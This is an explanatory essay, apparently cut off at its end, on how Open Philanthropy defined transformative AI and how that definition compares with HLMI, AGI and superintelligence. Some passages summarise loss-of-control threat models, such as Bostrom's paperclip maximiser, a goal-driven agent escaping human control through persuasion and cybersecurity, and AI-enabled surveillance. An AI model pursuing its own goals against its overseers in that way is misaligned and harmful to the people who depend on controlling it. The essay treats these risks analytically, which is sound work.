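# How Open Philanthropy came to define transformative AI by its consequences

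## What Open Philanthropy was and how it chose causes

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, defined transformative artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It wanted a term for how much AI would matter, because it had to decide how much of its grant money should go to AI. The better-known terms for advanced AI at the time described what a machine would be able to do.

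### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, mainly ones that serve the global poor, to donors of all sizes. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) wrote that this method constrained the researchers in two ways. They declared their areas of interest in advance and turned away anything outside them, and they had to favour charities that could use almost any sum, because they could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring. A new arm, GiveWell Labs, would take about a quarter of the research time and could recommend anything in any field. Donors had promised it at least $1 million before it had named any projects.

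Much larger sums came from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017), and the couple give through a foundation called Good Ventures. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, Tuna recalled that most people had told them to follow their passions, advice that "didn't get us very far". They chose to work with GiveWell instead of building their own research staff.

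In August 2014 the partners renamed the venture the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open to any field and open about its reasoning, and that the project was for now "only a brand". It was still legally part of GiveWell when the definition of transformative AI appeared, and became separate on 1 June 2017. One reason Karnofsky (2017) gave in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* was that the project did "significantly more debatable work" than GiveWell, and he did not want to risk GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness.

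Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. About $11 million of the 2016 total was for work on potential risks from advanced AI. Grants needed the approval of both Tuna and Karnofsky, who wrote the definition of transformative AI that same year.

The organisation later dropped "Project" from its name, and on 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as a step towards serving many donors, after a decade spent mostly helping Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. One of its funds is now called Navigating Transformative AI.

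Three staff members matter most to the history of the term. Karnofsky led the project and, until the separation, was also Co-Executive Director of GiveWell. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. According to a biographical entry, *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2025.

Luke Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, announced that Muehlhauser was taking a research position at GiveWell, which then still housed the Open Philanthropy Project. He started there as a Research Analyst.

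Ajeya Cotra also started as a Research Analyst, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra*. She joined in July 2016, two months after Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI. By early 2021, when she took readers' questions online in *AMA*, she was a Senior Research Analyst and had released a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive. She has since moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

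Open Philanthropy, introducing a list of staff writings on AI, said that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its programme staff often disagreed, so none of the three should be read as speaking for the whole organisation. The definition comes closer to a collective position than most of these writings. Karnofsky wrote "we define" when he stated it, and "I" when he went on to say how likely transformative AI was.

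### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell Labs started from a suspicion that philanthropists gave the least critical thought to their choice of cause. In Open Philanthropy's 2012 post *Strategic cause selection*, the researchers guessed that this choice explains most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does. A cause is the field around one problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing animal suffering.

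Open Philanthropy compared causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, how deeply it affects them, and how much good a major success would do. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large funders. Tractability is whether there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to significant progress. When a cause looked strong on some combination of these, staff talked to a few experts and read the background material. If it still looked strong, they investigated for longer, with many more interviews and sometimes a few trial grants, and only then searched for a specialist to run a programme. They settled on the first set of causes in 2015 and 2016.

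The organisation's usual example is now lead poisoning, for which it launched a pooled fund in 2024. It has estimated annual deaths from lead at around 1 million in the announcement of its new name and at over 1.5 million in Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. Either figure is comparable to the number of deaths from malaria or tuberculosis, yet philanthropists had been spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem. Efforts to reduce lead exposure had also already worked in Bangladesh. Researchers reported in 2019 that turmeric there contained a great deal of lead, the country's food safety authority stepped in, and a later study estimated that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%.

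In 2015, AI fit the criteria much less well than lead did. It was certainly neglected, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress. He also recalls that the early grants felt "highly speculative" and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the work back, which amounts to low tractability. And no one could count the victims, as one can with lead. The case for AI had to rest on its importance, which lay almost entirely in the future, so staff needed a way to describe how large the effect might be.

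The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved in the same direction more generally. It reports that it gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability, which it has found hard to judge a few years ahead.

### Hits-based giving

On 4 April, a month before the definition of transformative AI, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the sizes of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. This approach can favour a cause with an enormous possible effect and poor odds, which would lose out under any rule that rewards likely success. Karnofsky expected a few huge successes to account for much of the good that philanthropy does and to make up for many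 failures, as in venture capital.

His illustration uses two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so he rated the two as equally promising. If success would prevent 20,000 deaths instead, with the same odds, the expected value would be 2,000, four times that of the safe grant. The risky grant would then be the better choice by expected value, despite its 90% chance of achieving nothing, and would remain so until its chance of success dropped below 2.5%.

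That threshold is the method's weak point, because nobody can measure whether a speculative project has a 10% or a 1% chance of success. At 1%, the same gamble would prevent only 200 deaths in expectation, far fewer than the safe grant. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, says staff suspect their models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and accepts this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants in some cases.

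Karnofsky's evidence that long shots are worth funding came from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that helped start the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields that many credit with saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Both examples were picked after they had succeeded. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias, but replied that he had not drawn them from a huge pool of candidates. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't provide the success rate needed to calculate the expected value of funding long shots.

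In practice, staff seldom had probabilities to use in their calculations, so they looked at the best and worst plausible outcomes of a project and used the best one as a measure of its importance. For American policy, the best outcomes they had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) thought some causes needed a larger standard of comparison, and looked for one among the most significant developments in history.

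He settled on the agricultural revolution, when people took up farming, and the industrial revolution, because he believed both had changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser later charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

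### Ability and consequences

The existing terms for advanced AI were defined by comparison with humans. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in a survey of AI researchers, is AI able to do the work of most professions no worse than a typical person would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest. Each term sets a higher standard than the one before. For example, a system that could do most jobs competently but could not do original mathematics would be HLMI but not AGI.

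All of these are definitions by ability, which specify what an AI system can do, usually in comparison with a human. A definition by consequences specifies how much the system changes the world, whatever its abilities. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* makes the same distinction, with AGI and superintelligence defined by ability and transformative AI by consequences.

A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A machine equal to a human at every intellectual task would be AGI, but if it were so expensive to run that nobody used it, the world would change little. Conversely, Karnofsky imagined systems that could speed up science enormously by analysing papers, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, yet lack many human abilities. A funder who watched only for AGI could miss such systems. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly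 objects that the older terms imply we should be concerned mostly with AI that is human-like or very general.

Even Open Philanthropy did not always separate an AI system's intelligence from its effect on the world. In its later list of staff writings, it described transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and also alter the course of civilisation. Its 2016 definition required only a transformative effect on the world.

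Anyone who forecasts AI needs a milestone, a stage of development to which they can assign a date or a probability. A funder must choose whether to plan around a milestone defined by AI's abilities or one defined by its consequences. Researchers can test whether a machine has reached a given ability, but the world may change well before or after it does. Defining the milestone by consequences ties the forecast to what the funder cares about, but by the time anyone can observe the change, it will be years too late to make the grants that might have prepared for it.

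## Human-level ability as the milestone, 2012 to 2015

In 2015, the year before they defined transformative AI, staff at Open Philanthropy used HLMI as their milestone. Karnofsky had already questioned whether AI would need to match humans in every area before it changed the world, in a long 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

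In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved proper discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

As he understood it, the Institute thought that someone might build a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way" within 20 to 100 years. He called such a computer AGI, though it is closer to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. It would pursue whatever goal its designers had given it, and humans could not stop it. The Institute therefore wanted a theory of how to give it a goal that fits what humans want.

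In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, his example of a tool, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself. Nearly all existing software kept the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky thought a programmer could build a very intelligent system and leave out the instruction to act. Such a tool would be much safer than an agent, and he thought it should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

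Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky quoted this argument and found it vague. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky classed the tool as a kind of "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky had already rejected that comparison, because the Oracles he had seen the Institute discuss still had goals of their own, and Google Maps has none. They disagreed about whether a machine could be a very powerful planner without having goals of its own.

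Others told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the Institute's theory too. He may be right, but he was conceding that agents could arrive even if tools are possible and safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* goes further and argues that tools tend to become agents. It traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

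Another of Karnofsky's objections matters more for the choice of milestone. Specialised programs were already far better than humans in some domains, and the number of such domains was growing. He thought these programs might make the world unrecognisable before anyone built AGI, and so make any earlier theory of AGI useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. This argument applies to both tools and agents, since a specialised program could transform an industry whether it gave advice or acted on its own.

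### Why he changed his mind

In 2012, Karnofsky put a lot of weight on who agreed with the Institute. He later explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had expected any important topic to have experts. He had therefore thought that if AI experts did not support the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it, and his best guess was that these arguments concerned tools and agents.

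He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. The reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more. Its message seemed to him very similar to the Institute's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that getting a machine's goals to match human values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher answer the book with anything like his argument about tools. By early 2015, a conference on AI risk had convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

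He also had technical reasons. Researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and this method might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system had reached its answer, but Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show its reasoning. He still thought tools had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

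The technical reason is the better of the two. If AI researchers had hardly thought about the subject, as Karnofsky had come to believe, the fact that they didn't mention tools was weak evidence against the idea. Neither reason counts against his other argument, that specialised AI might change the world first.

He published this account in September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI by then, and the new vocabulary may have influenced his memory. For example, he recalled that in 2007 he had found it easy to imagine AI being "extremely transformative for society".

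### The August 2015 report

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, published its first report on the cause, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Staff called it a shallow overview, meaning they had worked on it for a fixed time and had not vetted it to their usual standard. They thought it plausible that people would develop systems this century able to do "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform". For dates, they used Müller and Bostrom's milestone of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and reported that many AI researchers saw a substantial probability of reaching it within 10 to 40 years.

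The danger that staff described in most detail came from *Superintelligence* and also started from HLMI. Bostrom argued that AI might go very quickly from HLMI to something far more intelligent than humans. An agent that intelligent with a badly chosen goal could do enormous harm while doing exactly what its designers had specified. In one of his deliberately simple scenarios, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

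Staff did not endorse all of Bostrom's arguments, but they gave two reasons, both concerning ability, for taking the danger seriously. The first was that humans' greater intelligence has left the welfare of many other species dependent on human decisions. The second was that evolution had fairly little time to improve on the intelligence of our ancestors, so even a small advantage over humans might have dramatic effects. Staff described both reasons as impressions and said they had not documented the facts behind them.

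### The Müller and Bostrom survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom published a short version of the results in 2014, in time for staff to use it. They chose a new term, HLMI, and defined it by what a machine could do, because "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and put some respondents off, and terms such as AGI would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups.

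They asked respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The table gives the median year for each group.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
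| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors (TOP100) | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The TOP100 group's mean dates were 2034 for a 10% chance, 2072 for 50% and 2168 for 90%, all later than its medians. Respondents could name years centuries away but none before 2012, and a few very distant dates raise the mean a great deal. The averages also leave out everyone who answered "never". On the 90% question, 28 people gave that answer, about a sixth of the total, so the published dates are earlier than they would be if those answers counted.

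The combined figures are weighted towards enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 TOP100 respondents were leading experts, and that the largest group came from a conference on AGI. The TOP100 results are therefore the ones to use, but the other 71 members did not reply. People who think HLMI is a confused idea may be less likely to answer questions about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the TOP100 members who had not replied. Two then replied, and both expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, which is only slightly reassuring given how few they were.

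The definition was also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should perhaps have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents who read the phrase differently were giving dates for machines with different abilities, since a machine might master hundreds of specialised professions and still be unable to clean a hotel room or look after a child.

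### The case for a milestone defined by ability

Defining the milestone by ability makes it easier to ask experts about. An AI researcher has some basis for judging when a machine could do an accountant's work. To say when AI would transform society, the researcher would also have to predict how fast firms would adopt it, what governments would forbid and which jobs people would want to keep for humans.

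In an October 2015 review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that the interest lay mostly in "what machines can do, not how they do it". He was comparing ability with design, and the comparison did not involve consequences. He thought abilities were probably easier to predict over the long term, because more money can be made from a useful ability than from any particular way of achieving it. A milestone based on ability also avoids the dispute about tools and agents, since either could meet it.

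Researchers can also repeat the question later and compare the answers. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and a new group surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The forecasts look stable, although the change in wording makes the comparison less exact.

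Another advantage is that a developer can test a system for an ability before releasing it, when it has not yet affected society. The developer could give the system an accountant's or a lawyer's usual work and compare the results with those of typical professionals.

This matters most to a funder worried about losing control of AI. Bostrom argues that the danger comes from a system's abilities, which it might acquire in its developer's laboratory before adding anything to the economy. If AI went from HLMI to superintelligence in months, a funder who waited for society to change would have no time to act.

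The strength of this argument depends on how fast that transition is. Müller and Bostrom also asked how long after HLMI it would take machines to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The TOP100 group's median answer was a 5% chance within two years and a 50% chance within 30. GiveWell staff were also uncertain, and noted that chess programs took decades to go from playing at the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. If the transition were that slow, AI would probably have large and visible effects long before anyone lost control of it.

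### Narrower AI might come first

GiveWell staff thought an AI would probably need very broad abilities, including strategy, persuasion and cybersecurity, to escape human control. A narrower system that could only help with science might significantly change both the world and the risks from AI before anyone developed fully general AI. Staff also cited Karnofsky's 2012 argument that advanced tools might come before agents.

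Some of the dangers in the report did not require HLMI. Governments could use machine learning to analyse surveillance data, which staff expected in the shorter term. More advanced AI might help run a country's military operations, and merely anticipating this might make rival countries less stable. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a researcher at the technology company Baidu, suggested that this could be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Staff thought that misuse might be as important as loss of control. HLMI was a poor milestone for misuse, because a government could do a lot of harm with a system that couldn't do most jobs.

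HLMI was still the milestone for which staff had dates, and they cited the survey's 10% forecasts as a reason to start work early.

### Muehlhauser's test of human-level ability

In his review, Muehlhauser asked what anyone knew about when HLMI would arrive, and answered "Very little". In most of the earlier surveys, the participants were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for HLMI, or had not been chosen by an objective criterion. He thought only the TOP100 survey avoided all three problems, and wanted someone to repeat it every three to five years with more participants.

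Even good surveys might reveal more about how people guess than about AI. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems unreasonable without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, had charted past predictions, and he estimated from her chart that the median predicted date had become about one year later with each passing year.

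The main alternative was to estimate how much computation a human brain does, and then work out when a computer that powerful would be affordable. Most estimates of when such a computer would cost $1 million ranged from a few years before 2015 to about 2055. But estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought that software would delay HLMI more than hardware would. When he revised this part of the review in April 2016, he was inclined to give such calculations "very little weight".

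He himself estimated a 70% chance that HLMI would arrive in roughly 10 to 120 years. If the other 30% is split evenly, he gave about a 15% chance of HLMI within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with his confident prediction elsewhere in the review that it would not come so soon. He called the estimate unstable and said that on another day he might have answered 15 to 90 years.

Part of the trouble was that forecasters might have been predicting "radically different things" under the same name. Muehlhauser therefore proposed a more exact test. An HLMI would be a machine that could

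- do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list,
- perform each one at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do it,
- learn it with no more than six months of training, and
- cost at most 10,000 times as much as that person.

The cost limit is so high that a machine could pass the test and be of no use to almost any employer. For a worker who earns $50,000 a year, the limit is $500 million. The 95% requirement, on the other hand, makes the milestone late. Machines improve at different jobs at different rates, and Muehlhauser expected that by the time they matched humans in the last few occupations, they would be vastly better than humans in many others. AI would then seem to "woosh" past the milestone, unless the last abilities to reach human level were the ones AI needs to improve itself. A funder who waited for a machine to pass this test might miss most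 of the change.

Muehlhauser varied these numbers to suit different concerns. For someone interested mainly in the job market, he suggested a machine that could replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after up to a year of training and at the same cost as a human. For someone worried about loss of control, he suggested a machine that could match a worker at the 90th percentile in a few chosen occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, after a month of training and at any cost.

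A machine could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Cheap systems that took over most office and sales work might be hopeless at computer security, and a system that excelled at AI research might cost too much to replace anyone. Muehlhauser was still measuring ability, but he chose which ability to measure by the consequence he had in mind. Seven months later, Karnofsky defined the milestone directly by its consequences.

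## The 2016 definition by consequences

Karnofsky published his definition on 6 May 2016, in a post that gave the background to Open Philanthropy's plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He left the risks for later posts because he first wanted to explain what kind of AI he had in mind and why it might matter as much as anything in history.

### From importance to the two revolutions

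Karnofsky wanted to classify possible AI systems by their effect on the world. He started from importance, meaning how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He then considered whether any development within a cause could compare with the most significant in history. He thought none could for most of the issues Open Philanthropy worked on, but that it would be a mistake to leave out any that could.

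In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, he wrote that people who had studied the matter would mostly agree that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had changed civilisation permanently, but cited none of the literature.

Both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed using their intelligence. He thought a machine that could do the same kind of work might set off another change of that size. It might outperform people in a wide range of jobs and so transform the economy, possibly quickly. Or it might contribute so much to science or engineering that some other powerful technology arrived far sooner than anyone expected.

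Karnofsky answered the objection that a change this large is too far-fetched to plan for by pointing out that two had already happened in about 10,000 years. By itself this is weak support, since an average of one every 5,000 years gives only a 0.4% chance of another in any 20-year period. He also argued that each revolution had sped up innovation and growth, and had arguably made further revolutions more likely. The precedents show that such a change is possible, but any case that it is likely has to come from evidence about AI.

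### The broad and detailed definitions

In Karnofsky's broad definition, transformative AI is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of the two revolutions. He called this rough and conceptual. Because it left so much to the reader's judgement, he added a detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The science condition: AI systems could do everything human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
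- The jobs condition: AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- The direct condition: a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The "other technology" in the science condition could come from many fields. Karnofsky listed developments that might be transformative on their own, including much better ways to modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap and clean energy, and manufacturing with atomic precision. If an AI could work out unaided how to produce such energy, and the energy then changed civilisation, the AI would count as transformative. He did not necessarily expect AI to work alone in practice, because he thought scientists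 and AI might make faster progress together. He specified unaided work to distinguish this kind of AI clearly from the systems of 2016.

Whether an AI meets the jobs condition can depend on whether one counts jobs or wages. Imagine a world of 100 workers, of whom 30 have desk jobs at $60,000 a year and 70 do physical work at $15,000. The desk workers earn $1.8 million of the $2.85 million total, or 63%. An AI that could do every desk job and nothing else would fail the condition by number of jobs but meet it by wages. Karnofsky thought AI with such broad abilities would probably transform the economy. He also expected it to be far better than people in some domains, and therefore likely to meet another of the conditions.

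The direct condition covers AI that changes the world without inventing some other technology or replacing most workers. For example, a government might use AI to watch an entire population with very few officials. Karnofsky separated this from the science condition because AI that meets the direct condition is part of the transformative technology, whereas an AI scientist only has to help create it.

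### Where the two definitions come apart

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the broad one. He gave no counterexamples, but they are easy to construct.

An AI could meet the jobs condition and leave the world much as it was. Suppose it could do 60% of the jobs of 2016 at the same cost as the people who do them, but governments forbade it or customers disliked it. The cost limit makes this outcome more plausible, because an employer has little reason to replace a person with a machine that costs the same unless the machine is also faster or better. An AI could also meet the science condition without bringing about the transition, for example if it could have developed a revolutionary source of energy but human scientists got there first. Only the direct condition rules out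 such cases, because it requires the transition itself.

AI could also meet the broad definition without meeting the detailed one. For example, AI assistants might make every scientist five times as productive but always need a scientist to direct them. If the resulting discoveries changed the world as much as industrialisation did, the assistants would be transformative under the broad definition. On a strict reading, they would meet none of the detailed conditions, because they couldn't do the research unaided or do most jobs, and Karnofsky did not intend the direct condition to cover AI that speeds up work on other technologies.

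The detailed definition therefore combines ability and consequences. Its science and jobs conditions both concern what AI systems are "capable of", as the definition of HLMI does, but Karnofsky used consequences to decide how much ability to require. He chose half the world's jobs or wages because he thought that would probably be enough to transform the economy. Muehlhauser had reasoned similarly in 2015, when he suggested different tests of ability for people with different concerns. People usually quote the broad definition, but Karnofsky used the detailed one wherever his comparisons and predictions needed more detail, including his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This was sensible, because researchers have a much better basis for judging whether machines will soon be able to design experiments than whether civilisation will soon change.

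### Judging whether it has arrived

Karnofsky also wanted the detailed definition to help someone decide, at a given time in the future, whether transformative AI had been developed. The science condition is badly suited to this because it depends on what people "ultimately" credit with driving the transition. Suppose two identical AI systems each design a new manufacturing process in 2030. One process spreads and transforms the world by 2070, and the other fails because a vital raw material runs short. Historians in 2080 would class only the first system as transformative, but nobody in 2030 could have found any difference between the two systems.

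Muehlhauser points out in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that Heron invented a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary factors were missing. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) adds in *AI Governance* that most people would not have seen anything revolutionary in the first domesticated plants or the steam engines that did eventually change the world. Even experts and funders can be slow to recognise what they have. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they built their aeroplane two years later. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before anyone produced convincing evidence that it worked and a major funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, saw that it deserved substantial funding.

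The direct condition also requires hindsight, because someone has to establish that AI-based surveillance or weapons were the main cause of a transition. The jobs condition is the only one that people could apply on the day an AI system appears. They would need a list of tasks, the wages people earn for them and the cost of running the system.

Karnofsky tied that list to 2016, and he had good reason to fix the year. When machines take over a task, people move to other work. Most people before the industrial revolution worked on the land, and machines now do much of what they did, but most adults still have jobs. If the list were continually updated, AI might transform the economy several times over without ever being able to do half the jobs that remained. A fixed list still includes the work that machines have taken over. But it also becomes outdated. An AI that met the condition in 2060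 might be doing tasks that few people had done for decades, and its arrival might make little difference.

A stronger objection is that nobody could run the test even with a perfect list. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider OpenAI's definition of AGI, under which autonomous systems outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This is close to the jobs condition, although Karnofsky didn't require AI to do better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a definition describes the state of the world, not an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether people will let it run large experiments on human patients, and they think people should not and will not allow this. They add that a laboratory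 cannot imitate the messy conditions of real work well enough, so until AI has spread through the economy, nobody will know whether it can automate the work.

The medical example is the weaker part of this argument, because the jobs condition concerns what AI is able to do, and a surgeon who loses her licence is still able to operate. The point about messy conditions is harder to answer. A tester can give an AI the accounts of a hundred real companies, but part of an accountant's job is to find out what a client has forgotten to mention. Such tests would leave doubt about whether the AI could do the whole job, but they would still be informative, and a funder could have the results years before the economic data. AI Snake Oil also rejects the obvious alternative, a definition based on benchmark scores, because developers then build systems that do well on the benchmark and may be of little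 use elsewhere.

### Transformative AI without general intelligence

Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than superintelligence, AGI or HLMI. He thought anything that qualified as one of these would probably meet the jobs condition, but a system could be transformative without being any of them. If that is right, transformative AI is at least as likely as HLMI to arrive by any given date. This allowed him to use Müller and Bostrom's survey as evidence about transformative AI, although he had major reservations about the survey.

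In another footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky wrote that a superintelligence, AGI or HLMI could fail to meet the detailed definition of transformative AI if it cost too much to compete with human workers. He considered this a fairly minor discrepancy because computing tends to become cheaper quickly. That is reasonable for a moderately expensive machine, but the discrepancy is larger under Muehlhauser's 2015 test, which allowed an HLMI to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker. If the cost halved every two years, such a machine would take about 27 years to match the worker's wage, longer than the period of Karnofsky's forecast.

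An AI that meets one of these other definitions could fall short of the 2016 definition for reasons besides cost. AGI and superintelligence are defined by intellectual work, and a brilliant program without a capable robot body could not pick fruit. It might still meet the wage condition, as the AI that does only desk jobs would in the imaginary world of 100 workers, but in the real world that would depend on how much of total pay goes to physical work. HLMI has a similar problem because "most professions" is ambiguous.

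To show that AI might transform the world without general intelligence, Karnofsky described systems that succeed in a small number of domains:

- AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- AI that is limited in most areas of science might still speed up progress in a few very important ones.
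- AI that interprets huge amounts of data with little human labour might bring about a dramatic leap in surveillance.

He wrote that whether surveillance counted as transformative would depend on how it turned out in practice. A worldwide system that made it impossible to organise against any government might qualify, but a better camera network in one city would not.

The scientific examples fit the broad definition better than the detailed one. The detailed definition's science condition requires an AI to do everything necessary in a scientist's job, which would usually include carrying out experiments. An AI that read papers and designed experiments, but left people to carry them out, might speed up science enormously and still fail the condition. Karnofsky said he required so much because AI that met the condition would "likely dramatically accelerate" research. But his own examples suggest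 that AI that didn't meet it might do so too. On this point, the detailed definition excludes some of what the new term was meant to include.

He gave two reasons for including narrower systems. One was that their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. The leap in surveillance, for example, might threaten people's freedom even if the AI stayed under human control.

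His other reason was about timing. He thought there were many possible routes to transformative AI, and that some did not require a machine to reproduce all, or even most, of what a human brain does. Having more routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of success over some period, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The real routes are not independent, since a breakthrough in machine learning would help with all of them, so the combined chance would be lower than if they were, but at least as high as the chance for the most likely route.

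Combining the probabilities of different outcomes into one estimate for transformative AI is valid, but a forecaster can then raise the estimate by counting more outcomes as transformative. A funder can't tell from a high estimate whether to prepare for mass surveillance, unemployment or an AI that pursues its own goals.

### What the definition leaves out

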